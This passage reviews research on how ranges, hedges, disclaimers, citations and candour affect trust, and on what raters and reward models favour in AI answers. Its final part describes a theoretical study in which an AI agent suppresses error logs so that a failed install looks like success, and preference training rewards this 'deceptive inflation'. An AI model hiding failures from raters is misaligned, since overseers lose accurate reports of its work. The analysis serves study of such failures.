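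Three kinds of statement are easy to confuse. A numerical range gives limits, as in "offices accept between 60% and 80% of late applications" (an invented figure). A verbal hedge expresses doubt about a particular claim without giving a figure, as in answer B. A general disclaimer, such as "AI can make mistakes", applies to everything a system produces.

### Ranges and verbal hedges

Much of the evidence concerns official statistics. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website. In the first, participants read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, for example that 1,484,000 people were unemployed. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000.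 A third read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

The table combines the four online experiments. It gives the effect of each statement, in standard deviations, compared with the estimate alone.

| | Range | Verbal hedge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.21 |

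A randomly chosen reader of the bare estimate would trust it more than a reader of the range would trust the range about 54% of the time. For the verbal hedge, the figure is about 65%. If raters picked answers in those proportions, and a model began by writing each version equally often, training with β = 0.25 in the formula would lead the model to leave out the range about two thirds of the time and the hedge about 92% of the time. This is only an illustration, because each participant saw one version, and a rater who saw both side by side might prefer the one with more information.

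In the experiment on migration figures, people with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the number less to begin with, but they reacted to the uncertainty in the same way as everyone else. The BBC experiment, with 1,531 readers of a live article, found no effect on trust when the article gave the unemployment rate as "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)".

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern among 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read about the share of people in their seventies who needed hospital care after catching COVID-19. On a seven-point scale, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points and a verbal hedge lowered it by 0.26. The hedge also lowered trust in the source by 0.12 points, while the range had no significant effect on it. In a second experiment,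 with 2,309 people in Britain, only the hedge reduced trust in the number, and neither reduced trust in the source. No form of uncertainty raised trust in either experiment, so a developer can't count on raters to reward answers that express it.

Readers may forgive a range partly because they don't take it in, so their tolerance doesn't by itself show that models should use ranges wherever they can. In the British experiment, participants who read a forecast of 591 COVID-19 deaths a day, with a range from 371 to 1,081, rated it no more uncertain than did those who saw 591 alone. Van der Bles and colleagues' participants did notice ranges, but halving or doubling the width made no significant difference to how uncertain the number seemed.

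Adding the word "estimated" or "around" had even less effect. It changed neither trust nor how uncertain the number seemed, which makes it the safest caveat for a model optimized for good ratings, but nearly useless to the reader. Reporting a fall in unemployment as "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" did not significantly lower trust in the number, but reporting it as "116,000 (±99,000)" did, although both give the same information. In the migration experiment, neither format significantly lowered trust.

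Lower trust can also be reasonable. In an exploratory analysis, van der Bles and colleagues found that stating uncertainty reduced trust by making the number seem less certain, which is sensible if the reader had not considered that it might be wrong. Similarly, *The effects of quality of evidence communication* describes an experiment on eye protection against COVID-19 in which statements about the quality of evidence served their purpose. People who learned that the evidence was of low quality trusted the information less, and were less inclined to wear the protection, than people who learned that it was of high quality.

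Averages also hide disagreement between readers. In several studies covered by the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, people judged a government that gave ranges for environmental health risks. Between 25% and 49% took the range as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% took it as a sign of the opposite. In small focus groups about breast cancer screening, a confidence interval confused women in the less-educated groups and lowered their trust, while women in the more-educated groups generally wanted patients to see it. Raters with more education than the citizens a model serves could therefore approve a format that many of those citizens can't use.

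### Candour about drawbacks

An answer can also be candid by including facts that count against what the authority wants. In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) compared persuasive official messages with balanced versions that gave benefits and drawbacks, described the uncertainty and the quality of the evidence, and corrected likely misunderstandings.

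In the first experiment, on COVID-19 vaccines, the 1,959 participants trusted the balanced message about as much as the persuasive one (5.39 against 5.28 out of 7, or 0.08 standard deviations). In the second, on building a nuclear power station, the 1,034 participants trusted the balanced message slightly more (4.92 against 4.70, or 0.17 standard deviations). In both, the balanced message did best relative to the persuasive one among people who were sceptical of vaccines or nuclear power. Only the 14% of participants in the vaccine experiment with the most favourable views of vaccines trusted the persuasive message slightly more.

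Participants in the nuclear experiment also judged whether the message was balanced and open about uncertainty, and they rated the balanced version higher on every such question. Perceived transparency therefore followed real differences in content. But the balanced message included many facts and figures, so the result doesn't show that readers would reward a single vague caveat.

The persuasive message about nuclear power produced more support for a new power station than the balanced one, even though readers trusted it less. A model rewarded for readers' trust would therefore learn to write the balanced message, while one rewarded for readers' agreement with government policy would learn to write the persuasive one.

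Trust and acceptance also moved in opposite directions in a larger project. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reported that openness about a vaccine's drawbacks increased trust but made people less willing to accept the vaccine. Vague reassurance increased neither. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* puts the sample at more than 13,000 people, half Danes and half Americans. Lower acceptance is a problem for a public body that counts vaccinations, but it could mean that the information helped citizens decide, if the drawbacks were real and the message kept them in proportion.

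Some of the benefit of admitting uncertainty appears only later, when people receive new information. In an online experiment in December 2020, researchers described a hypothetical vaccine to 2,165 people and gave some of them a confidence interval for its safety and effectiveness. The interval did not reduce belief in the figures. When the vaccine then turned out worse than expected but still within the interval, people who had seen the interval kept more of their confidence in it. In another experiment, people heard a government representative speak about vaccine effectiveness and then received conflicting information. Those who had heard a confident announcement lost 0.34 standard deviations more trust than those who had heard an uncertain one. A rater who judges an answer immediately after reading it can't take these later effects into account.

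### Hedges in AI answers

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether hedges in AI answers affected how often people reached the right answer. The study gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people couldn't answer unaided. Everyone could search the web, and three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong on half the questions. For one of these three groups, half the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

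| | No AI | AI, no hedges | AI, first-person hedges | AI, impersonal hedges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 114 | 104 | 92 | 94 |
| Participants' own answers correct | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Participants' answers matching the AI's | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |
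| Perceived transparency (1–5) | – | 4.04 | 3.93 | 4.01 |

First-person hedges raised participants' accuracy by nine percentage points but made them less confident in the AI's answers and less willing to use it. Impersonal hedges had no significant effect compared with unhedged answers. A developer who trained the AI to increase people's willingness to use it would have removed the wording that most improved their accuracy.

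Perceived transparency did not change significantly. The researchers measured it by asking participants whether they felt they understood what the AI's answers were based on and when they might be wrong. On average, all three groups somewhat agreed. The group that saw no hedges was mistaken about knowing when to doubt the AI, since their answers matched the AI's 81% of the time even though the AI was wrong half the time.

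The gain in accuracy may not carry over to most citizens' questions. Anyone who rejects a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question is left with the right one, but someone who rejects a wrong deadline still has to find the correct one. The AI was also so unreliable that people did better without it. A citizen whose own research is right 74% of the time gains by doubting a system that is right 50% of the time, but would usually lose by doubting one that is right 95% of the time.

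The strength of the hedge also affects whether people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer introduced by various phrases. They relied on it 96% of the time after "I am certain it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 4% after "I'm not sure, maybe it's". The chat models in the study used "I'm not sure" far more often than any other expression of doubt. If a model uses it for answers that are probably right, people will disregard a lot of good information.

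Xu, Song and Lee found a less favourable result for hedges in 2025. In their experiment, 156 people played the word-guessing game Codenames with advice from a language model. Some advice was phrased confidently ("I'm sure that"), some was hesitant ("It could be"), and some was plain, with neither kind of phrase. Plain advice led to the highest trust, satisfaction and performance in the game, whether or not the advice was accurate. A model trained on these players' satisfaction would therefore drop both confident phrases and hedges. The style that players rated highest also led to the best performance, unlike in the medical experiment. This may be because a player can do little with a vague doubt about a clue, while a person with a medical question can look it up.

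Trust ratings can also fall as people become more curious. *人机互动中不确定性表达的双重效应* (2025), whose title means "Dual Effects of Uncertainty Expression in Human-Computer Interaction", describes an experiment in which 547 people discussed a disputed scientific topic with a language model. When the model expressed a lot of uncertainty, people trusted the content and its source less, but had longer conversations with more turns. Nguyen's account of clarity as a signal to stop would predict the longer conversations. More questions don't guarantee better answers, but trust ratings alone would have missed this increase in engagement.

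### When a hedge tells the reader something

A hedge helps a reader decide which answers to check only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Let w be the share of all answers that are wrong, h₁ the share of wrong answers with a hedge, and h₀ the share of right answers with one. The chance that a hedged answer is wrong is then

P(wrong, given a hedge) = w × h₁ / (w × h₁ + (1 − w) × h₀)

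Suppose a model is wrong 20% of the time and hedges 60% of its wrong answers but only 10% of its right ones. A hedged answer is then wrong 60% of the time and an unhedged one 10% of the time, so the hedges help the reader decide which answers to check. If the model instead hedges 30% of its answers whether or not they are right, hedged and unhedged answers are both wrong 20% of the time. The model sounds just as modest, but its hedges no longer help the reader decide what to check.

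Kim and colleagues placed their hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. Participants who saw first-person hedges still reported doing their own web search more often for hedged answers (34%) than for unhedged ones (23%). Their accuracy was about the same on both (76% and 74%), as one would expect if the hedged answers needed checking no more than the others. Well-placed hedges could therefore have helped more. The benefit in this study may have come from a general wariness of the system, which was justified because the system was wrong so often.

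Real models' wording is often a poor guide to their accuracy. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) describe language models as frequently overconfident, even when their accuracy is questionable. Developers can try to correct this by training models to use calibrated language, but someone has to check the answers for accuracy to find out whether the training worked. Asking raters whether an answer sounds suitably modest isn't enough, because both models in the example would pass.

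### General disclaimers

A disclaimer under every answer is an extreme case of a hedge unrelated to accuracy. It can correct a reader who thinks the system never makes mistakes, but it can't show which answers are wrong. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, note that users often accept wrong answers uncritically even though warnings are everywhere on the major platforms.

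In October 2023, researchers in Germany showed 508 adults a conversation in which a fictional chatbot answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. One group also read a disclaimer saying that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might have quality problems. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers. It accounted for at most about 0.5% of the variation in trustworthiness, compared with about 23% for people's existing attitudes to chatbots. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

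More than half the participants failed a check on whether they remembered the information about data sources. Excluding them did not change the result, so inattention can't be the whole explanation. The chatbot's answers were also correct, so a fall in trust would not have improved anyone's beliefs about sunscreen. The experiment shows that a disclaimer of this kind barely lowers a chatbot's ratings. Researchers would have to include wrong answers to learn whether it protects anyone.

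More specific warnings have larger effects. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) compared a generic disclaimer with four more detailed warnings about using language models for health questions. People who saw the detailed versions were generally less comfortable relying on a language model instead of a search engine, though the size of the difference varied by task. It was consistent for medical questions, but for emotional companionship people preferred the language model whichever version they had read. Explaining the mechanism behind the risk had no significant effect on trust. A developer who wanted users to feel comfortable would keep the generic disclaimer, although making users uncomfortable doesn't by itself help them spot errors.

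### Telling people that an official can decide

Discretion differs from scientific uncertainty. "An official may accept a late application" states a definite rule about the official's powers, and a model can give it with complete confidence despite the word "may". "I'm not sure whether you can apply late" expresses uncertainty about the rule itself. Because the two sentences look alike, a rater in a hurry, or a reward model that has learned to mark down "may" and "it depends", could penalise both.

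None of the experiments on ranges, hedges and disclaimers told people that an official could lawfully decide their case either way, so their effect sizes shouldn't be used to predict how people would respond to being told this. Unlike an uncertain unemployment figure, a discretionary decision can depend on what the reader submits. The woman from the hospital, for example, can improve her chances by enclosing her discharge letter.

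The experiments on giving reasons, such as those on school rules and Dutch police recommendations, are more relevant because they concern what authorities do to people. But explaining a decision already made is different from telling someone, before they apply, that a decision could go either way. Grimmelikhuijsen's visa and welfare-fraud cases differed in subject as well as in how much discretion the official had, so they can't separate the effects of the two. This evidence is too indirect to show whether mentioning the official's choice would make readers view answer B more or less favourably.

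An experiment on disclosing discretion would have to look for two kinds of harm. Some people with a good case may not apply because nobody told them they could, which was the danger when Emma's answer left out border officers' discretion, and some with a poor case may apply because the answer raised false hopes. Researchers could ask half the participants to play someone who had been in hospital and half to play someone who forgot, show them different answers, and ask whether they would send the form.

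Suppose answer A led 20% of each group to apply, and answer B led 80% of the hospital patients and 30% of the forgetful people to apply. A third answer, "It's up to the official", might lead 60% of each group to apply. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an answer should do more than mention discretion. The third answer is candid and encourages many people to apply, but it doesn't help them judge their own case. Answer B does, because it includes what officials usually accept. An agency with good records could also publish how often late applications succeed for each kind of reason. A model could then give the woman a figure instead of a verbal hedge, provided the figure came from those records.

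## What raters and reward models favour in AI answers

Preference training can reward answer B only if raters prefer it to answer A, or a reward model standing in for them scores it higher. Researchers can study those preferences before any training by looking at which answers people choose and which get high scores from reward models. Their two main methods can give opposite results for the same feature.

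### Comparing answers and rewriting them

Regression uses choices that people have already made. Suppose thousands of people have each picked the better of two answers, and a researcher wants to know whether citations win votes. She adds the difference in citations to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(m_A − m_B + β × d)))

Here m_A and m_B are the general strengths of the models that wrote the answers, d is A's lead over B on citations in standardised units, and β is the weight that best fits the votes. If the models are equally strong and β is 0.2, an answer that is one unit ahead on citations wins about 55% of the time.

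A positive β doesn't prove that people voted for answers because of their citations. Answers with more citations may also cover the subject more fully, and people may be voting for that.

The other method is to change one feature and hold the rest fixed. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o to rewrite an answer to make it longer, for example, and change nothing else. Rewriting can introduce other changes, such as smoother phrasing, so they had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to remove the added feature. They then compared the two rewritten versions, which should differ mainly in that feature.

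Researchers have mostly applied these methods to general-purpose questions. In the largest dataset described here, only 19% of questions asked for a fact, and the rest asked for things like analysis, recommendations or creative writing. Hardly any of the evidence comes from citizens asking about their own cases, and they may read answers more carefully than someone trying out a chatbot.

### Citations that do not support the claim

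For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a public website where people asked two anonymous AI models a question and voted for the better answer. Nearly all the models had web search. In seven weeks they collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes. Answers with more citations tended to win (β = 0.209).

For about 800 of the conversations, the researchers also used a language model to compare each claim with the page cited for it. Citations that supported the claim (β = 0.29) and irrelevant citations (β = 0.27) were both associated with more votes. Between two equally strong models, one extra unit of either kind corresponds to a win rate of about 57%. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

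Answers that make more claims usually have more citations of every kind, so some of these votes may have been for the claims rather than the citations. Answers that linked to technical sites, community blogs and social media also got slightly more votes, while those that linked to Wikipedia got slightly fewer, possibly because its articles are broad and often out of date on recent events. Users could see a site's name without opening the page, but they had to open it to check whether it supported the claim.

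Randomised experiments give stronger evidence that citations themselves have an effect, although they measure trust instead of votes. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI search results to 4,927 American adults. Their nine questions included whether immigration takes jobs from US citizens and whether higher taxes on the wealthy raise revenue. Adding references increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and it made no difference whether the references were valid, invalid, broken or made up. The effect was larger among people with less education. Someone asking about her own tax bill, however, might be more inclined to follow a link than someone asking about policy.

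A smaller experiment did find that relevant citations raised trust more than random ones. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in every answer. The answers had no citations, one or five, and the links were either relevant or taken at random from other participants' questions. One citation raised trust about as much as five, which suggests that the advantage of heavily cited answers in *Search Arena* may partly reflect something other than the number of links.

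Random and relevant links looked the same until a participant hovered over the number and saw the web address. Participants did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, just under 10%. When they checked random links, they trusted the answer no more than answers without citations (7.55 out of 10, against 7.73). Hovering took a second and showed only the address. A rater would have to read the page to know whether it supported an answer about late applications.

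Developers have known about unsupported citations since the first AI search engines appeared. For *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), trained raters checked answers from four such products in early 2023. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The raters still rated the answers 4.50 out of 5 on average for being helpful and informative.

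| System | Rated helpful and informative (1–5) | Citations that support their sentence | Sentences fully supported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5% | 58.7% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0% | 67.6% |
| perplexity.ai | 4.56 | 72.7% | 68.7% |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6% | 11.1% |

Liu and colleagues reported a correlation of −0.96 between the ratings and the share of supporting citations. That figure can be calculated from the four pairs of averages in the table, so it compares four products and is weak evidence about whether any particular well-cited answer will seem less useful. The correlation probably arose because Bing Chat copied closely from its sources, which made its citations accurate even when the copied text didn't address the question. For a question about competition and cooperation in the evolution of society, it copied material about biological evolution, which raters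 rightly found unhelpful.

The products have changed a great deal since 2023, and Neeva's search engine has closed, so the percentages are out of date. YouChat's results are still a useful warning, because its answers got the highest rating even though citations fully supported only about one sentence in nine.

### Length, lists and jargon

Longer answers also tended to win in *Search Arena* (β = 0.334), though the effect was less than half as large when the user wanted a fact (0.156). Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found a similar preference for length in PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people from around the world rated 29,347 answers. Participants rated answers from up to four models to the same opening question on a scale of 1 to 100. After controlling for the model and other features of the text, an answer one standard deviation longer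 than the others scored 5.6 points higher, and one standard deviation more use of lists and headings was associated with a score 1.9 points higher.

When Bharadwaj and colleagues changed length alone, people preferred the shorter version, choosing the longer one only 33.7% of the time. This result is compatible with the earlier preference for longer answers if people like what longer answers usually contain but dislike padding. In ordinary data, longer answers tend to contain more, and a regression cannot fully separate length from content, whereas the rewritten answers were longer without containing more. The participants also differed. Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited experienced AI raters and required them to justify each choice in writing, which may have made them more critical than casual website users.

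The reward models in the study chose the padded version 60.1% of the time. Unlike the people, they seem to have learned to reward length itself. A reward model is fitted to ordinary human choices, so if length and content go together in its training data, it can predict those choices quite well from length.

Jargon shows the same process more clearly. In a sample of the data used to train these reward models, annotators picked the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. When the researchers added jargon to an otherwise similar answer, people chose the jargon version only 20.9% of the time, while the reward models chose it 47.5% of the time. The models had not learned people's dislike of jargon. They would have shown little preference between "discretionary extension of the statutory period" and "an official may accept a late application", although the second would serve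 a citizen better.

With lists, by contrast, the reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. Training a reward model to dislike lists would therefore make it worse at predicting people's choices, but it might still make it a better judge of answers to citizens. A list of steps can help someone fill in a form, but it can also make an incomplete set of steps look complete. None of these studies tested whether readers notice a missing item more easily in a list or in a paragraph.

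### Vagueness and tone

The word "vague" can suggest a hedged answer like "it may depend on your circumstances", but Bharadwaj and colleagues meant something more specific. They told GPT-4o to produce an overview that "sounds comprehensive" by touching briefly on many aspects of a subject without explaining any of them. For the heating grant, such an answer might read:

> Late applications involve several considerations, including the deadline, your personal circumstances, the available evidence and the policies of your local office.

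Everything in it is true, and it even alludes to discretion, but the woman from the hospital still doesn't know whether to apply.

Reward models preferred the vague version about 61% of the time. They disagreed with people's majority choice in more than half of the pairs, so they predicted what people wanted in these pairs no better than chance. Three proprietary language models used as judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also favoured vague answers much more than people did.

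The human raters in this part of the study were three of the researchers. The questions were mostly about research on language processing, which ordinary participants would have struggled to judge. The comparison therefore shows that the models diverge from experts who can tell when an overview is empty, but not that lay raters would do better than the models. A rater who knew nothing about heating grants might well mistake the vague answer for a thorough one.

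Evidence on confident tone is thinner. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Hosking and colleagues that people judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are. In their own analysis of PRISM, cautious phrases made almost no difference to ratings (0.05 points out of 100, with a standard error of 0.16). This is encouraging for answer B, and the effect is smaller than that of hedges in some of the trust experiments. However, the measure only counts phrases, so it mixes useful caveats with empty ones, and raters may have rewarded one kind and penalised the other.

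Refusals and statements such as "as an AI" lowered an answer's score by 2.1 points for each standard deviation increase in this language. The measure combines refusals with disclaimers, so the penalty may come mainly from people who got no answer. The penalty was about a point smaller in conversations about controversial topics, where people may expect refusals and disclaimers.

In one part of Li and Aral's experiment, coloured highlights showed how confident the AI was in each passage. The highlights also reduced trust, whether they marked only the doubtful passages or the confident ones as well.

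### Honesty as a criterion

If raters overlook candour, a developer could ask for it explicitly. Many developers now have a language model rate answers using a written scoring guide, or rubric. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) includes ten such rubrics, each of which scores a different quality from 0 to 4. An answer earns full marks for honesty only if it "proactively surfaces limitations and uncertainty when relevant". An answer that invents any action or evidence can score at most 0.9.

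Under the honesty rubric, the judge should focus on "sincerity and disclosure, not factual correctness". A separate rubric covers correctness, which makes sense because an honest answer can be mistaken. But a judge following the honesty rubric could give full marks to both the version of answer B that describes a real exception and the version that invents it, because their wording is identical.

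"Disclosure" in the rubric also mostly concerns the model's abilities, the sources of its information and how certain it is. The rubric gives "I don't have live web access" as an example of honest wording. Adding that sentence to the start of answer A could improve its honesty score, but the woman would still not know about good cause. Sentences of this kind were also associated with lower ratings in PRISM, so a developer who combined the rubric with ordinary users' ratings might find that the two conflict.

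Raters can check much more on some rubric items than on others. The table applies items from the honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and clarity rubrics to a question like the one about the grant.

| What the rubric asks for | What a rater needs to check it |
| --- | --- |
| Good organisation and no unexplained jargon | The answer |
| Speculation kept apart from known facts | The answer, for the wording; the rulebook, for whether the "facts" are known |
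| Sources that exist and are appropriate | The cited pages |
| No claim to have done something the model did not do | A record of the model's actions |
| Accurate central claims | The rulebook |
| Major steps and caveats included | The rulebook and knowledge of the office's practice |
| Advice that fits the user's situation | The case file, or questions to the user |

The honesty rubric penalises an answer that "omits salient limitation that materially affects user trust". Answer A arguably does this, but a judge without the rulebook cannot tell. A strict judge might assume that every rule has exceptions and mark down any answer that doesn't mention one, which would reward answers that invent exceptions.

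Sprejer and colleagues also tested how much each rubric helped predict overall preference. They combined the ten scores in a statistical model and fitted it to preferences for 2,000 answers. Truthfulness, instruction-following, clarity, conciseness and logical consistency contributed most reliably. Honesty, harmlessness and depth of explanation contributed least.

This is weak evidence that people don't care about honesty. The preferences came from a language model playing 14 characters, such as a parent, a lawyer and a child. The researchers measured importance by statistical significance, not effect size. Honesty scores may also have overlapped with truthfulness scores and so added little information. The result does show that a developer can include an honesty rubric that hardly affects the combined score.

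### What people say they want

Before rating any answers in PRISM, participants said how important various qualities were to them. On average, they rated the importance of factual and informative answers at 88.7 out of 100, second only to helpful and relevant ones. Chen and colleagues asked whether people who cared more about a quality also rewarded it more.

Whether people who cared more about a quality also rewarded it more in their ratings depended on how the quality was measured. When the measure was based on features of the text, such as the density of numbers and names as a stand-in for "factual and informative", caring more made almost no difference (0.08 rating points on average, which could be chance). When the measure was other participants' opinions of the model that wrote the answer, people who cared more about a quality rewarded it by 0.93 points more.

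People therefore seem to reward the qualities they say they value, as they perceive them, but this perception is only loosely related to the text features meant to measure it. Longer answers seemed more factual and informative to readers, while the density of numbers and names had almost no relation to that impression. Both measures are crude, and nobody checked the answers for accuracy, so the longer ones may really have been more factual. But a developer who asks raters to reward "transparent" answers should expect them to reward whatever makes an answer seem transparent.

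Specific requests were a better guide to how people rated answers. People who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight in their ratings, even in later conversations. "Tell me if there are exceptions" may similarly be a more useful instruction than "be transparent", though the study did not test such requests.

### Ratings without a preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the more basic objection that some ratings express no real preference. They draw on a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many had no opinion but answered anyway. Other people form a preference on the spot from whatever the wording or layout brings to mind. Others have stable preferences but understand the question differently,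 so one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive.

To see how much rater inconsistency matters, researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data. The majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing raters at random would also change some close verdicts, and the remaining raters are not necessarily right. But the researchers found that the inconsistency leaned in a particular direction, so collecting more ratings of the same kind would not average it out.

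People can rate answers inconsistently and still have stable preferences. Chen and colleagues analysed PRISM, one of the two datasets Ghafouri and colleagues used. They estimated what each person rewarded from one half of that person's conversations and then from the other half, and the two estimates barely agreed (an average correlation of 0.02). But their simulations produced similarly low agreement for people with stable preferences, because most participants had only about six conversations. A developer needs many ratings from one person before concluding that the person has no real preference.

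Ghafouri and colleagues think ratings work reasonably well when raters share an understanding of the question, have stable views and can express them through the rating task, as when one answer is plainly better. They suggest repeating items, rewording them and changing the order to find out which ratings stay consistent. These checks would catch a rater who picks between A and B at random, but not one who picks A every time because it has a link. That rater's preference is real and stable, but was formed without knowing about the exception.

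### Instructions, experts and corrections

A developer could fairly reply that these problems come from careless rating and that better methods exist. Liu and colleagues, for example, gave their 34 raters written guidelines, a qualifying test and personal feedback, and asked them narrow questions such as whether a cited page supported a sentence. When three raters judged the same answer, pairs of them agreed more than 82% of the time. These raters found the unsupported citations that *Search Arena*'s users apparently overlooked.

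The researchers paid raters for about four minutes to judge an answer with citations and a minute and a half to judge one without. None of these studies had trained and untrained raters judge the same answers, so the benefit of training remains an inference. Agreement among raters also doesn't establish accuracy, since raters who all lack the rulebook can agree on answer A.

Experts may know the rules, but they don't know what the user was trying to do. Three experts judged 100 pairs of answers from *Search Arena* and, excluding ties, agreed with the original user's choice 68% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because users made mistakes, and some because the experts didn't know why the users had asked. In the heating grant example, a caseworker would notice the missing exception but wouldn't know that the applicant had been in hospital unless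 she said so.

Correcting reward models also works to some extent. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs of answers without a given flaw, added the flaw to the rejected answer, and trained the reward model further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each flaw. Disagreement with people fell by about 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon. For length it fell by only 3 points, which could be chance, and for lists and flattery it rose slightly. A combined correction for three flaws reduced the preference for jargon from 47.5% to just over 23%, close to people's 20.9%, and lowered the score on a general test of reward models by less than one point. Uncorrected reward models may be unreliable in other ways too. In Balepur and colleagues' planning experiment, most were only slightly better than chance at picking the plan that helped people more.

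A developer could adapt this method to omissions. For each of several hundred questions, someone would write an answer like B and make a copy without the sentence about the exception. The developer would then train the reward model to score the complete versions higher. A language model can reliably add or remove padding or jargon when given a general instruction, but it cannot do this reliably with exceptions, because someone has to know which ones are real. If the 30-day limit were absolute, the same procedure would train the reward model to score the answer with the invented exception higher.

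## Why approval and disclosure can separate

A rater who doesn't know that an exception exists can't reward an answer for mentioning it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes theoretically what preference training does when raters see only part of what happened. In its model, the rater guesses the rest, estimates each piece of work's average quality given those guesses, and chooses between two pieces of work according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with these estimates in place of the true values.

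If the developer treats the rater's choices as though the rater had seen everything, the reward model learns the rater's estimates of value. Training then steers the model towards the behaviour with the highest average estimate, even if another behaviour has a higher average value.

### Errors missing from a log file

In the main example, an AI agent installs a graphics driver on a user's computer and may then try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on the graphics card. The rater sees only a log. The agent can install CUDA normally, so that the log records success or failure, or add a command that suppresses error messages. If the installation fails with errors suppressed, the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped after the driver.

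The driver is worth 1 point. Installing CUDA adds 10, a failed attempt costs 5, and hiding the failure costs a further h. Let q be the rater's suspicion, meaning the probability that a log with no word about CUDA conceals a failure. With h = 1, the values are:

| After installing the driver, the agent | True value | Rater's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| installs CUDA | 11 | 11 |
| fails, with the error in the log | −4 | −4 |
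| fails and hides the error | −5 | 1 − 6q |
| stops | 1 | 1 − 6q |

The last two rows produce the same log, so they share an estimate of q × (−5) + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − 6q. Hiding a failure scores better than reporting it when 1 − 6q is greater than −4, which means q is below 5/6. For other penalties, the threshold is 5/(5 + h). Even a rater who is 80% sure that the silent log conceals a failure gives it −3.8, slightly more than the −4 for an honest error message.

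Suppose the installation works half the time and q is one half. Normal logging has a true average score of 3.5 points, and the rater's estimate is also 3.5. Suppressing errors has a true average of only 3, but the rater's estimate is 4.5, so training selects suppression.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A behaviour shows it if the rater, on average, overestimates it more than the best available behaviour and also scores it higher. Here the average overestimate rises from 0 to 1.5. The definition concerns the effect on the rater's beliefs, so it applies whether or not the model has anything like an intention to deceive.

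A more suspicious rater can cause the opposite problem. Suppose CUDA has only a one in ten chance of installing and q is 0.9. The agent should stop after installing the driver, which is worth 1 point, but the rater would estimate the value of the silent log at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with errors visible averages −2.5, both in actual value and in the rater's estimate. Trying with errors suppressed would get an estimate of about −2.9. Training therefore favors the open attempt, even though it will probably fail, because a visible failure proves that the agent hid nothing.

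In overjustification, the rater underestimates the work less than before, but the work itself is worse. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting going through last week's work. The supervisor learns more about that work, but they have no time left to discuss what to do next, so the student gets less help.

They also prove that at least one of the two faults must occur if training selects a behaviour that isn't truly the best, while the best one falls short of the top score. The proof starts from an identity:

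rater's estimate = true value + overestimate − underestimate

The selected behaviour has a higher estimated value than the best behaviour but a lower true value. Compared with the best behaviour, it must therefore have either a larger average overestimate (deceptive inflation) or a smaller average underestimate (overjustification). The theorem assumes that comparisons are unlimited and that the same events always produce the same log.

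The result does not show that every rater with a partial view causes harm. For example, when CUDA installs half the time, a rater with q above 5/6 gets the right behaviour. The result also does not give the size of the loss. Lang and colleagues tested their examples only on an artificial rater and a handful of possible events, and the agent's behaviour switched almost exactly where the algebra predicted. They acknowledge that real people don't calculate expected values over everything that might have happened.

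### The same faults in an answer to a citizen

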